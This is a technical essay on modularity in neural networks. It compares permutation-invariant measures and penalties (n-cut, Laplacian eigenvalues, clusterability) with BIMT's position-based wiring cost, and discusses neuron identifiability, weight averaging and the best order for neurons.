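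The L1 rows look strange because the shuffled networks have much lower n-cuts than the trained ones. This is probably because L1 concentrates the large weights on a few neurons, which form a dense core. Shuffling scatters those weights so thinly that the graph splits into groups by chance. The baseline is then too easy to divide, so failing the test is only weak evidence that a network lacks clear groups. But the pruned L1 networks have an n-cut of 10.06, close to that of an untrained network, so they show no sign of clear groups either. BIMT's penalty is a form of L1, so this test may have the same problem when applied to BIMT.

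Further experiments suggest that the structure comes from learning. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Before pruning, the n-cut of these networks stayed at the level of untrained networks, and after pruning it matched that of their shuffles. With only 3,000 random images and no dropout, all ten networks memorized the labels and had lower n-cuts than every shuffle. The pattern of deleted connections does not fully explain the low n-cuts, because pruned networks also had lower n-cuts than copies in which only the nonzero weights were shuffled.

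The structure of the task also mattered. Filan and colleagues put two narrow digits side by side in one image. In one dataset the two digits were always the same, and the network had to name the digit. In the other they were drawn independently, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it had to read both halves. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the average shuffle for the sums but only 0.11 below it for the matching digits. The same experiment with clothing pictures gave a much smaller difference. Networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either alone, contrary to the prediction that a mixture might encourage separate modules.

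In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, the vertices of the graph are channels instead of single neurons. Small convolutional networks never passed the shuffle test after pruning. A larger one, VGG, passed in all five runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, when training included both dropout and pruning. Filan and colleagues also compared six published models trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, with 100 shuffled versions of each. Five models had a lower n-cut than all 100 shuffled versions, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than 99 of them. But the models' n-cuts were only about 1% to 7% below the average for their shuffled versions.

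Removing the coordinates still leaves arbitrary choices in the measurement, such as the number of groups, which also affects the outcome. When Filan and colleagues divided pruned networks into 4, 7 or 10 groups, nearly all passed a stricter test with 320 shuffles, but none passed when divided into two groups.

### A penalty on the eigenvalues

The Laplacian can also supply a training penalty. Its lowest eigenvalue is always 0, and the number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of disconnected pieces in the graph. The second-lowest, λ₂, measures how close the graph is to falling into two pieces. It is the lowest possible value of

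Σ Aᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / Σ kᵢyᵢ²

where the first sum runs over the edges, kᵢ is the degree of neuron i, and the numbers yᵢ are not all zero but satisfy Σ kᵢyᵢ = 0.

A good division guarantees a low λ₂. If every neuron in group X gets the number 1/vol(X) and every other neuron gets −1/vol(rest), the condition holds, only edges between the groups add to the numerator, and the fraction equals the n-cut of the division. λ₂ is the fraction's minimum over all allowed y, so it cannot be higher than the best n-cut for two groups.

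For λ₂ to work as a penalty, a low λ₂ must also guarantee a good division. If λ₂ is low, strongly connected neurons must have similar values of y. But the values cannot all be equal, because their weighted sum is zero. So if the neurons are lined up in order of y, there must be a point on the line that little weight crosses. The Cheeger inequality guarantees that cutting the line at the best point gives a two-group n-cut of at most 2√(2λ₂). With λ₂ = 0.005, for example, some division has an n-cut of 0.2 or less. A theorem from 2014 extends the result to k groups and the k-th eigenvalue.

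In the four-neuron layer, suppose connections within the two modules have weight 1 and connections between them have weight ε. Then λ₂ = 2ε/(1 + ε), which is also the n-cut of the two modules. λ₂ is 0 for separate modules (ε = 0), 0.18 for ε = 0.1, and 1 for the full layer (ε = 1).

Reordering the neurons turns L into PLPᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues, so the penalty is permutation-invariant. λ₂ is still, in effect, a wiring cost, but it uses the best positions for the graph instead of fixed ones. If yᵢ is neuron i's position on a line, the numerator is the sum of each edge's weight times its squared length. λ₂ is the minimum of the ratio over all possible positions, and the denominator ensures that bunching the neurons together doesn't lower it.

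The gradient works differently from that of BIMT, however. Increasing the weight between neurons i and j changes λ₂ in proportion to

(yᵢ − yⱼ)² − λ₂(yᵢ² + yⱼ²)

This is positive for neurons far apart on the line, so the penalty weakens their connection, and negative for neurons close together, so the penalty strengthens theirs. BIMT, by contrast, only pulls weights towards zero.

Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, in networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. To prevent training from lowering the eigenvalues by merely rescaling neurons, they set the incoming weights and bias of each hidden neuron to a fixed overall length and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. They then penalized the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. Each row is an average over ten networks:

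| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruned | n-cut | Mean n-cut of shuffles | Networks below all 50 shuffles | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

They conclude that the penalty makes networks more clusterable, in absolute terms and relative to their shuffles, with little loss of accuracy. No single pair of rows supports all three claims. Without pruning, accuracy held up and the n-cut fell, but the n-cut of the shuffles fell further, so the sizes of the weights may account for much of the change. With pruning, more networks passed the test, but the penalty lowered accuracy by almost four percentage points.

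Even so, the n-cut fell in both comparisons under an objective with full permutation symmetry. This is evidence against the conjecture of Liu and colleagues if the conjecture means that a symmetric objective cannot favor modules. It does not show whether the usual penalties, L1 and L2, favor modules enough.

Filan and colleagues kept these networks small because the eigenvalues took so long to compute. They say in a footnote that most of that time was due to a coding problem they noticed only when the paper was ready to publish, so their experience is weak evidence of how long the computation has to take. In principle, a full eigenvalue calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons. It would take about 380 times as long for the networks in their main experiments, which have 1,818 neurons instead of 251. But the penalty needs only the lowest few eigenvalues, which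 faster methods can find.

### Random tags at the start

Filan and colleagues also tried a method that needs much less computation and changes only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of c tags at random. They then multiplied each weight between neurons with different tags by a number β below 1, and each weight between neurons with the same tag by 1 + (1 − β)(c − 1).

With c = 10 and β = 0.6, connections between tags start at 0.6 times their usual strength, and those within a tag start at 4.6 times. About one connection in ten falls within a tag, so the average strength is still 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.

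On MNIST, the method lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 8.72 before pruning and from 8.88 to 5.75 after it, with no loss of test accuracy. Every network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled versions. Fashion-MNIST gave similar results. The method did little in convolutional networks, where Filan and colleagues used a milder β of 0.8. The small convolutional networks passed the shuffle test before pruning but not after, and VGG failed both times.

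The effect in the fully connected networks is larger than the effect of the eigenvalue penalty in the smaller networks it was tested on, but it is weaker evidence that training finds modules. The tags put groups into the weights before the network has seen any data. Pruning then deletes the smallest weights, many of which are probably connections that the tags weakened. The final groups may therefore reflect the tags more than the task. Still, the experiment shows that training does not remove existing modules, and that a modular network can be as accurate as an ordinary one.

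### Groups fixed in advance

A penalty can also keep neurons in preset groups throughout training. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, introduced an "enmeshment loss" that discourages interaction between groups. They withdrew the paper in July 2025, saying that some of their interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques had not scaled well. They referred readers to a newer paper with corrected results.

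In that newer paper, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, define the clusterability C of a weight matrix as the share of its squared weight that lies within groups:

C = Σ within groups wᵢⱼ² / Σ wᵢⱼ²

Training minimizes the prediction loss minus λC, which has the same effect as adding a penalty of λ(1 − C) to the loss. The term 1 − C is a kind of wiring cost with only two distances, 0 within a group and 1 between groups. Besides having a different number of distances from BIMT's penalty, it uses squared weights and divides by their total, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not lower it.

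Swapping two neurons in the same group leaves this penalty unchanged, but swapping neurons from different groups generally changes it. If the preset groups are the left and right halves of the sparse four-neuron layer, 1 − C is 0 in four of the 24 orderings, 0.5 in sixteen and 1 in the other four.

Hidden neurons are interchangeable before training starts, so the choice of which neuron gets which group label is arbitrary. Golechha and colleagues first tried to choose the groups by clustering the gradients. This gave a slightly better starting point, but the advantage disappeared during training, so they divided each layer into equal blocks of consecutive neurons instead. But in a network that is already trained, arbitrary blocks will usually cut across any existing modules, which further training must then rearrange.

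The number and size of the groups limit what the network can become, so they are not arbitrary in this sense. A task with one large part and one small part does not fit into four equal blocks. The eigenvalue penalty also requires choosing how many eigenvalues to penalize, though it does not fix the size of the groups. A wiring cost along a line fixes neither the number nor the size, which is an advantage when nobody knows how the task divides.

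The penalty does separate the groups. In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division into two groups that Golechha and colleagues found had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. With the penalty, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo a number perfectly while C rose to about 1 in every component they trained with it. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, they measured how far C could rise in each layer before performance suffered. This limit varied by layer and was usually higher for the matrices that lead into a block of hidden neurons than for those that lead out.

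Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues also looked for the smallest circuit that could recognize each CIFAR-10 label, by repeatedly deleting connections that made no difference. The circuits in ordinary networks had 61% more parameters on average than those in networks with the penalty. Part of this difference follows from the method, because complete separation into four equal groups removes three quarters of a layer's connections. An early version of the paper also reported that the groups specialized in different labels, but in the revised abstract they say their clustered models do not show more task specialization.

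### Positions that move with the neuron

Trainable coordinates move with their neuron when the neurons are reordered, so a distance penalty based on them keeps the permutation symmetry. But Mészáros and colleagues argue that if nothing kept the neurons apart, they would probably all drift to the center, where every connection is short. The penalty would then no longer favor any pattern of connections, and its benefits for modularity would disappear.

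In their spiking networks, distance is useful because it sets the delay of each pulse. With 128 hidden neurons on a plane, 256 coordinates replace the 16,384 delays that the network would otherwise learn separately. They apply the distance penalty only to the weights, so it does not move the neurons. They also divide each distance by the average distance so that the penalty does not grow with the size of the network.

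After training, a simple linear model could accurately predict a neuron's position from its input weights, so position was closely related to function. Even without any penalty, these networks seemed to rely mainly on short connections. Deleting the longest 5% to 30% of connections reduced accuracy less, and increased the modularity of the remaining graph more, than it did in networks with freely chosen delays.

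The clustering coefficient measures how often two neighbours of a neuron are also connected to each other. It was higher under ordinary L1 than under the distance-weighted penalty, which complicates the earlier finding that a distance penalty makes these networks more modular. Both results come from measures that ignore neuron order, but they differ on which penalty produces more tightly knit groups.

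*Training Neural Networks by Optimizing Neuron Positions* (Erb, Boccato and colleagues, 2025) goes further and removes the separate weights. The strength of a connection is 1 divided by the distance between its two neurons, and a trainable value for each neuron determines whether its outgoing connections are positive or negative. The method needs no wiring cost, because the network can only learn by moving its neurons. The neurons cannot all gather in one place, since that would make all the connections strong.

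On MNIST, a spatial network with 2,048 hidden neurons and 10,576 parameters reached 92.2% accuracy. A conventional network with the same number of hidden neurons had 1.6 million parameters and reached 97.5%. A conventional network with 14 hidden neurons, and about as many parameters as the spatial network, reached 94.3%. Erb and colleagues suggest that the spatial network does worse because moving one neuron changes all its connections at once. Among spiking networks, the spatial version was more accurate than the small conventional one (92.2% versus 90.3%).

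No finite distance gives a weight of exactly zero, so each neuron is connected to every neuron in the next layer. Deleting the longest connections removes the weakest of these. When Erb and colleagues deleted 95% of the connections after training, the spatial network was more accurate than even the large conventional one. Their results show that positions can largely replace weights, but not that learned positions create modules, because they did not measure modularity.

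### Defining modules and producing them

The argument from reordering is a strong one about how to measure modularity, but a definition of modularity does not affect training. Ordinary training produces networks that pass the weight-shuffle test even though most of their connection weight is between groups. Liu and colleagues' conjecture is about how to get clearer modules than these, which an order-free definition does not address.

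Someone who thinks neuron order is only a label could therefore still train with a wiring cost and judge the result by n-cut or Q. If swaps always found the best order, the wiring cost would act as an order-free penalty, because the lowest cost over all orderings depends only on the graph. The practical choice would then depend on which penalty gives the clearest modules for the least loss of accuracy. The experiments with eigenvalues and preset groups did not test this, since neither included a wiring cost for comparison.

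The random tags and the preset groups had strong effects in fully connected networks and small transformers, even though neither involves a realistic geometry. Both assign each neuron to a group before training starts, so the neurons are no longer interchangeable.

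## The case for fixed positions as a way to tell neurons apart

On a third view, fixed positions are useful even if no modules form, because they make separate training runs comparable. Ordinary training puts a given feature, such as a detector for vertical strokes, on a different neuron with each random seed. If each position has its own fixed properties that stay the same in every run, the feature may land on the same neuron every time. Bürgin and colleagues call this neuron identifiability. An analyst who worked out what neuron 17 does in one network could then expect neuron 17 to do the same in the next. Any fixed difference between positions might work, including random numbers, so distances have no special status on this view.

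### Averaging two networks

Averaging two networks' weights is one way to test whether their neurons correspond. For example, suppose networks A and B each compute σ(x₁) − σ(x₂) with two hidden ReLU neurons. In A, neuron 1 computes σ(x₁) and has an outgoing weight of 1, while neuron 2 computes σ(x₂) and has an outgoing weight of −1. B has the same two neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the weights of A and B gives two identical neurons, each with an outgoing weight of 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input, even though A and B both compute the function exactly. If we swap B's neurons before averaging, the two networks are identical and their average computes the same function.

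Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if every network on the straight line between their weights performs about as well as they do. Frankle and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 and found that the property holds for networks that share the first part of their training. It usually fails for networks trained from separate random starts. In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that it generally holds for those networks too, once the neurons of one are reordered to match the other's.

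The usual measure of failure is the barrier at the midpoint. With L for the loss and θ for all the weights of a network,

barrier = L(½θ_A + ½θ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

Activation matching, one of several ways to match the neurons, runs both networks on the same data, calculates the correlation between each neuron in A and each neuron in B, and picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. If neurons are identifiable, this step is unnecessary because the best match pairs each neuron in A with the neuron at the same position in B.

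### Networks with built-in asymmetries

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, built networks in which neurons are not interchangeable. In their W-asymmetric networks, each hidden neuron has its own random set of incoming weights that training cannot change. Swapping two neurons would put trainable weights where the fixed ones have to be. They prove that no reordering of the hidden neurons preserves the network's wiring if the fixed weights are all zero and no two neurons in a layer have the same set of trainable connections.

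In practice, zeros were not enough. The fixed weights had to be much larger than the trained ones, for example random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 where the trained weights had one of about 0.03. With large fixed weights, the networks could often be averaged directly. These are the average barriers for at least five pairs of networks per entry, where both members of a W-asymmetric pair have the same fixed weights:

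| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, after matching | W-asymmetric, no matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| ResNet eight times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, citations between papers | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The W-asymmetric networks did better without matching than ordinary networks did with it, although the results for the narrow ResNet varied widely between pairs. Lim and colleagues suggest that the matching algorithm may have missed the best order, or that other symmetries also matter. The trained W-asymmetric networks were often as far apart in weight space as ordinary ones, so the fixed weights had not forced every run to the same solution.

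A consistent neuron order may also help programs that take a network's weights as input. Lim and colleagues trained a simple network to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its weights. The predictions explained 33% of the variance in accuracy for ordinary classifiers and 59% for W-asymmetric ones. But a predictor that ignores neuron order also improved, from 86% to 94%, so neuron order cannot account for the whole gain.

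The syre method (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) keeps every weight trainable. It adds a fixed random number to each weight and multiplies the trainable part by a fixed random factor close to 1. According to Bürgin and colleagues, combining this with an L2 penalty almost surely removes a broad class of symmetries of the loss, including neuron swaps.

### The cost of moving a feature

Bürgin and colleagues describe both methods with one formula for a layer's effective weights, the ones that the network actually uses:

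W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training changes only W, while F and D are the same in every run. In a W-asymmetric network, D is 0 for the fixed weights and 1 for the others, and F contains the fixed values. In a network with some connections permanently removed, F is 0 and D contains only zeros and ones.

If two neurons swap positions, their effective weights move with them but the rows of F and D stay in place, so W must change to compensate and the trained weights may need to be larger. Training tends to keep weights small, either through an L2 penalty or through gradient descent's own bias toward small weights, so it should be more likely to produce some assignments of features to positions than others. Bürgin and colleagues therefore define the realization cost of a function at a given position as the smallest norm of trained weights, √(Σw²), that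 lets a neuron there compute the function.

The neuron only has to compute the function correctly on inputs that occur in practice. In photographs, for instance, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a neuron with no connection to one pixel can get almost the same information from the one beside it.

An example from Bürgin and colleagues has two neurons and four inputs. The inputs have the form (s, εs, t, εt), where s and t are independent values and the other two inputs are copies scaled by ε. Neuron 1 connects to the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 connects to the second and third. To respond to s with strength 1, neuron 1 needs a weight of 1, but neuron 2 needs a weight of 1/ε because it receives only the scaled copy. For t, the weights are reversed. With ε = 0.1, the total squared weight is 2 if neuron 1 responds to s and neuron 2 responds to t, and 200 if they swap. At ε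 = 0 the swap is impossible, and at ε = 1 both assignments require the same total. The connections are equally asymmetric in all these cases, so whether the asymmetry matters depends on the inputs.

In general, suppose the inputs vary in only k independent directions, which form the columns of a matrix U with orthonormal columns. On such inputs, all that matters about a neuron's effective weights is their projection a = Uᵀw_eff. Two quantities describe position i, with fᵢ and dᵢ for its rows of F and D:

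vᵢ = Uᵀfᵢ and Sᵢ = Uᵀ diag(dᵢ²) U

vᵢ is the projection that a neuron at position i has when its trained weights are all zero. Sᵢ determines how expensive it is to move away from vᵢ in each direction. If Sᵢ is invertible, the squared realization cost is (a − vᵢ)ᵀSᵢ⁻¹(a − vᵢ).

With rᵢ = aᵢ − vᵢ for the trained part of neuron i, swapping the functions of neurons i and j changes the total squared cost by the sum of three terms:

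- center term: (vⱼ − vᵢ)ᵀ(Sᵢ⁻¹ + Sⱼ⁻¹)(vⱼ − vᵢ)
- cross term: 2(vⱼ − vᵢ)ᵀ(Sᵢ⁻¹rⱼ − Sⱼ⁻¹rᵢ)
- mismatch term: rⱼᵀ(Sᵢ⁻¹ − Sⱼ⁻¹)rⱼ + rᵢᵀ(Sⱼ⁻¹ − Sᵢ⁻¹)rᵢ

The center term depends only on the fixed properties of the two positions and is never negative. The cross term reflects how much the trained weights offset or increase the difference between the fixed weights. The mismatch term is zero if trained weights are penalized equally at both positions. The total can be negative, which means that swapping the two features would lower the penalty.

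### Why large fixed weights work

When F is much larger than the trained weights, the center term dominates, and every swap raises the penalty a lot unless the two positions have nearly the same v. How close two positions get depends on the number of neurons, m, and the number of dimensions, k. Bürgin and colleagues show that for random fixed weights of size σ_F, the smallest gap between two positions is at least of the order of σ_F √k m^(−2/k). With 64 neurons and σ_F = 1, leaving out constants, this is 0.02 for k = 2, 1.0 for k = 8 and 4.4 for k = 32. Some of the 64 random points are very close together in two dimensions, but all the points are far apart in 32.

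Experiments on artificial data are consistent with this. Bürgin and colleagues trained W-asymmetric networks with 64 hidden neurons and measured accuracy at the midpoint between two networks. It was lower than the two networks' average accuracy by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 for k = 8 and 6.1 for k = 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the gap shrinks sharply as k grows. Lim and colleagues probably could not break the symmetry by fixing the biases for the same reason, because a bias gives each neuron only one number, which crowds the positions along a line.

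On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bürgin and colleagues trained W-asymmetric networks, some with large fixed weights and some with the fixed weights set to zero. With large fixed weights, fully connected networks could be averaged without first matching their neurons, and so could ResNets to some degree. With zeros, the loss barrier between networks was high, as it was for ordinary networks, and matching reduced it about as much. Proving that a network has no permutation symmetry is therefore not enough to show that its neurons are identifiable.

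Averaging is an indirect test, though. Bürgin and colleagues mention that Ito and colleagues (2026) could average increasingly wide networks without matching neurons or breaking symmetries, because the merged network behaves more and more like an ensemble. Activation matching gives more direct evidence. As the fixed weights grew, leaving every neuron in place matched activations almost as well as the best possible pairing, while random pairings remained much worse.

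Large fixed weights also limit what a network can learn. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and standard normal inputs, Bürgin and colleagues prove that

‖f − f₀‖ ≤ ‖α‖ ‖W‖

Here f is the trained network, f₀ has the same output weights α but only the fixed weights F in its hidden layer, and ‖f − f₀‖ is the root-mean-square difference between their outputs. If W stays small, the network is little more than a weighted sum of random features, and such sums cannot approximate some functions well. Lim and colleagues prove that W-asymmetric networks can still approximate a wide range of functions to any accuracy, provided that few weights per neuron are fixed. The two results are compatible because the second doesn't limit the size of the trained weights. The easiest way to make neurons recognizable is to make them hard to change, but a method that does only that is of little use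 for studying learned features.

### When random multipliers average out

Without fixed offsets (F = 0), every v is zero, so the center and cross terms vanish. Only the mismatch term can then tell positions apart. Bürgin and colleagues prove that it is often weak when D is random. Suppose the squared entries of D have mean μ and variance s², and never differ from the mean by more than b. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

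‖Sᵢ − μI‖ ≤ C(√(s²νΛ) + bνΛ), where Λ = log(2k/δ)

C is a constant, and the norm on the left is the largest amount by which Sᵢ differs from μI in any direction. The coherence ν measures how much of the inputs' variation a single input can carry. It is 1 if some direction of variation appears in only one input, and falls to k/d if the variation is spread evenly over all d inputs. When ν is small, Sᵢ is close to μI at every position, and the mismatch term almost disappears.

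The reason is averaging. If t inputs carry copies of the same value, the entry of Sᵢ for that value is the mean of the squares of t random multipliers. When t is large, these means are all similar, even if the multipliers differ widely.

Bürgin and colleagues copied each of two random values, a and b, to t of 20 inputs and trained networks to compute σ(a + b). Each hidden neuron kept a random 15% of its incoming connections. The trained networks could be averaged without matching their neurons when t = 1, but the barrier was high when t = 10. A given neuron has a 15% chance of receiving a when there is one copy and about an 80% chance when there are ten, so many more neurons can take over the same role.

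### A wiring cost as a special case

The case without fixed offsets includes a close relative of the wiring cost. With F = 0, each effective weight w is d times a trained weight W, so an ordinary L2 penalty on the trained weights becomes

Σ W² = Σ w²/d²

Each squared effective weight now has its own coefficient, 1/d². If d = 1/√length, the coefficient is the length of the connection, and the penalty is an L2 penalty weighted by length. (The vertical gap between layers keeps all lengths above zero.) The version with multipliers and the version with a length-weighted penalty have the same minima, but gradient descent approaches them differently because the multipliers slow changes to long connections.

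Only the mismatch term remains in the swap formula. If the inputs vary in every direction, it reduces to

Σ (rⱼ² − rᵢ²)(lengthᵢ − lengthⱼ)

where the sum runs over the inputs, and each length is the distance from that input to position i or j. This is the earlier formula for the effect of a swap on the wiring cost, with squares in place of absolute values.

The theorem that multipliers without offsets often fail to identify neurons assumes random multipliers. Connection lengths follow a regular pattern, so the theorem doesn't show that a length-based weight penalty is too weak to identify neurons. In a layer of 20 neurons with the width A = 2 that Liu and colleagues use, moving a neuron by one position changes the length of each of its connections by at most 0.1, while moving it from one end to the other can change a length by 1.9. A length-based penalty is therefore likely to determine roughly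 where in a layer a feature belongs, but not its exact position.

BIMT also uses absolute weights instead of squares, which changes how a neuron can make use of copies. Suppose four inputs are at positions 0 to 3 and the vertical gap is 1, so that lengths range from 1 to 4. A hidden neuron must respond with strength 1 to a value that appears at one or more of the inputs. With absolute weights, the cheapest solution uses only the nearest copy. With squares, it divides the weight among all the copies, at a cost of 1 divided by the sum of 1/length. For hidden neurons at positions 0 and 2, the lowest costs are:

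| Inputs with the value | Absolute weights, position 0 | Absolute weights, position 2 | Squared weights, position 0 | Squared weights, position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| all four | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Both penalties separate the two positions clearly when the value appears in one place. When it appears everywhere, the wiring cost does not separate them, and the squared version hardly does. So distances can fail to tell neurons apart for much the same reason as random multipliers, but only if the information is spread across the whole layer. In BIMT, the penalty might prevent this in the hidden layers by removing long connections, which would keep related information close together.

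There seems to be no direct test of whether a position-dependent weight penalty makes neurons identifiable. One could train pairs of BIMT networks from different seeds, then average their weights or check whether activation matching leaves the neurons in place. Diagrams published by Liu and colleagues show that the networks vary from seed to seed, which suggests that the positions do not fully determine the network that forms.

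### Orders that a grid cannot tell apart

Even a strong wiring cost leaves some neuron orders equivalent, because it depends only on distances. If the inputs and outputs can move too, as they can by default in BIMT, reversing the order of every layer preserves all the distances and so the cost. A feature could then appear at the left end in one run and at the right end in another.

With the coordinates that Liu and colleagues give, this is exactly true only if all the layers have the same number of neurons. They place neuron j of a layer with n neurons at Aj/n, so layers of different widths have slightly different midpoints. For example, between layers of 4 and 8 neurons, a connection at one end of the layers with horizontal length 0 has length A/8 after the reversal. Centering the layers would remove this small difference. Fixed inputs, such as the pixels in the MNIST experiment, break the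 symmetry more thoroughly, because a mirrored hidden layer would generally have longer connections to the inputs it uses.

The recurrent network in *Growing Brains* has more of these symmetries, because its hidden neurons are on a square grid and only the connections among them have a length penalty. Rotating the grid by a quarter turn or reflecting it preserves the lengths of these connections, and the inputs and outputs have no positions that could favor one orientation. Each trained network therefore has eight equivalent layouts, or two when the neurons are on a line.

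Neurons can also be interchangeable because of their weights. The wiring cost ignores signs, so two neurons that compute σ(x) and σ(−x) can swap positions without changing it if their outgoing weights have the same magnitudes. Networks may well use such pairs, since σ(x) + σ(−x) = |x| when σ is ReLU. Neurons with no connections can also swap without changing the wiring cost. If the roughly 300 unimportant neurons in *Growing Brains* had weights of exactly zero, they could be arranged among their positions in about 10⁶¹⁴ ways with the same wiring cost.

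Reordering the unused neurons is harmless because they carry no features. The eight orientations do affect a position-by-position comparison of two runs, but it is easy to try all eight, whereas an ordinary network has too many possible neuron orders to try them all.

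## What swapping neurons can and cannot change

Swapping two neurons leaves a network's predictions unchanged. The swap only relabels the neurons under plain L1, but with a position-dependent penalty it also changes how strongly the penalty shrinks their weights, which can affect which connections remain after training.

### The swap rule

Liu and colleagues swap neurons one pair at a time instead of searching for the best order of a whole layer. They score each neuron's importance by summing the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights, then select the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer. For each of these, they consider a swap with every other neuron in the layer and make the one that lowers the wiring cost most, if any swap lowers it. They run a round of swaps every S training steps. In the experiments on formulas, k was 6 and S was 200, so 20,000 training steps included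 about 100 rounds. For modular addition, handwritten digits and the transformer, k was 30.

Liu and colleagues say that a round requires O(nkL) computations in a network with L layers of n neurons. O(nkL) describes the number of candidate swaps, but the arithmetic grows faster because each swap needs its own calculation. A layer of 100 neurons with k = 30 has 30 × 99 = 2,970 candidate swaps, compared with about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. Soligo and colleagues, who use the same rule, write it as a loop that calculates the connection cost after every candidate swap. Even the shortcut formula, which uses only the weights of the two neurons involved, adds up about n terms for each neighbouring layer, so the arithmetic grows as n²kL.

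Ignoring the less important neurons does little harm, since a neuron with tiny weights adds almost nothing to the wiring cost in any position. A bigger limitation is that the rule moves only two neurons at a time. Suppose inputs sit at positions 0 and 1, and three hidden neurons sit at positions 0, 1 and 2. Neuron a connects to both inputs, b to input 1 and c to input 0, all with weight 1. In the order a, b, c, the horizontal wiring cost is 3. Swapping a and b raises it to 4, and each of the other two swaps leaves it at 3, so the rule makes no change. The order c, a, b has a cost of only 2, but reaching it means moving all three neurons at once.

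### The minimum wiring cost over orderings

What would BIMT produce if training always found the best possible network? Write f(w) for the part of the objective that ignores neuron order, namely the prediction loss and the bias penalty, and C(w) for the wiring cost. Let Pw be the network with weights w after a reordering P. The minimum wiring cost over orderings is

G(w) = min over P of C(Pw)

Replacing C with G does not change the lowest value of the training objective:

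min over w of [f(w) + λC(w)] = min over w of [f(w) + λG(w)]

The two objectives have the same minimum. First, G(w) is never higher than C(w), because leaving the neurons where they are is one of the allowed orderings, so the right side cannot exceed the left. Second, putting the neurons of any network w in the order that minimizes wiring cost leaves f unchanged and gives a wiring cost of G(w), so the left-hand objective can reach every value that the right-hand objective can. The best networks are also the same, except that their neurons can be in any order under the right-hand objective.

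G depends on the graph and the grid spacing but not on which neuron occupies which position, so it is a permutation-invariant penalty. The conjecture that networks lack modules because their objectives ignore neuron order therefore cannot be right as it stands. An objective that ignores order could reward exactly the same graphs as BIMT does, though it would be harder to compute.

The positions in an optimal BIMT network are arbitrary in the sense that someone could scramble them without losing anything the penalty had achieved in the graph. A good enough search would then find an equally cheap layout. The pressure on the graph is not arbitrary. In the four-neuron example, G is 4 for the layer with two separate modules and 20 for the fully connected one. (It is also 4 for the eight-weight layer whose neurons are all connected, so low G does not guarantee separate modules.)

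*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) used a penalty of this kind directly. Like *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, it moved the hidden neurons to the positions that minimize the connection cost, then calculated that cost. The positions were not restricted to a grid, so the hidden neurons needed no order.

Swapping neurons brings BIMT closer to gradient descent on f + λG, where G is the lowest wiring cost over all orders of the neurons. If one order is strictly the best, it stays the best under small enough changes to the weights, so G has the same gradient as the wiring cost in that order. Training that restored the best order before every step would therefore be doing gradient descent on f + λG. BIMT only approximates this, because its search for the best order is imperfect and runs only every 200 steps.

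The proof concerns the optimum, which training may never reach. Liu and colleagues added random numbers with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights of a network for modular addition. The modules mostly formed in the same places, but the connections from the second layer to the output were quite different. Liu and colleagues suspect that training has many branching points where a small disturbance leads to another solution. Unless these solutions are all equally good, at least some runs missed the optimum.

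Fixed inputs also make the positions less arbitrary. G then includes only reorderings of the other neurons, so the order of the inputs affects the result. Suppose one module of the four-neuron layer uses inputs 0 and 2, and the other uses inputs 1 and 3. The lowest wiring cost is 8, compared with 4 when one module uses inputs 0 and 1 and the other uses 2 and 3, although both graphs have two separate modules of the same size. The penalty therefore favors networks that combine neighboring inputs, whether or not those inputs belong together.

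BIMT avoids this by letting inputs move, except for image pixels, because neighbouring pixels usually do belong together. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the outputs could still move, and those for 1 and 7 ended up side by side, probably because the digits look similar. Where inputs must stay fixed, a researcher can randomise their order for each run, as one version of the experiments in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* did. This prevents one convenient order from helping every run.

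### Finding the best order

For one feedforward layer, the best order is not hard to find if the layers on either side stay where they are. No connection runs between two neurons of the same layer, so the cost of putting a neuron at a position does not depend on where the rest of its layer goes. In the example with three hidden neurons, the costs are:

| Neuron | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
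|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The task is to choose one entry from each row and each column so that the total is as low as possible. Here those entries are 0 for c, 1 for a and 1 for b. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly in time proportional to n³, so BIMT's swaps approximate a step that can be solved exactly. Activation matching, which pairs the neurons of two networks, leads to the same kind of problem.

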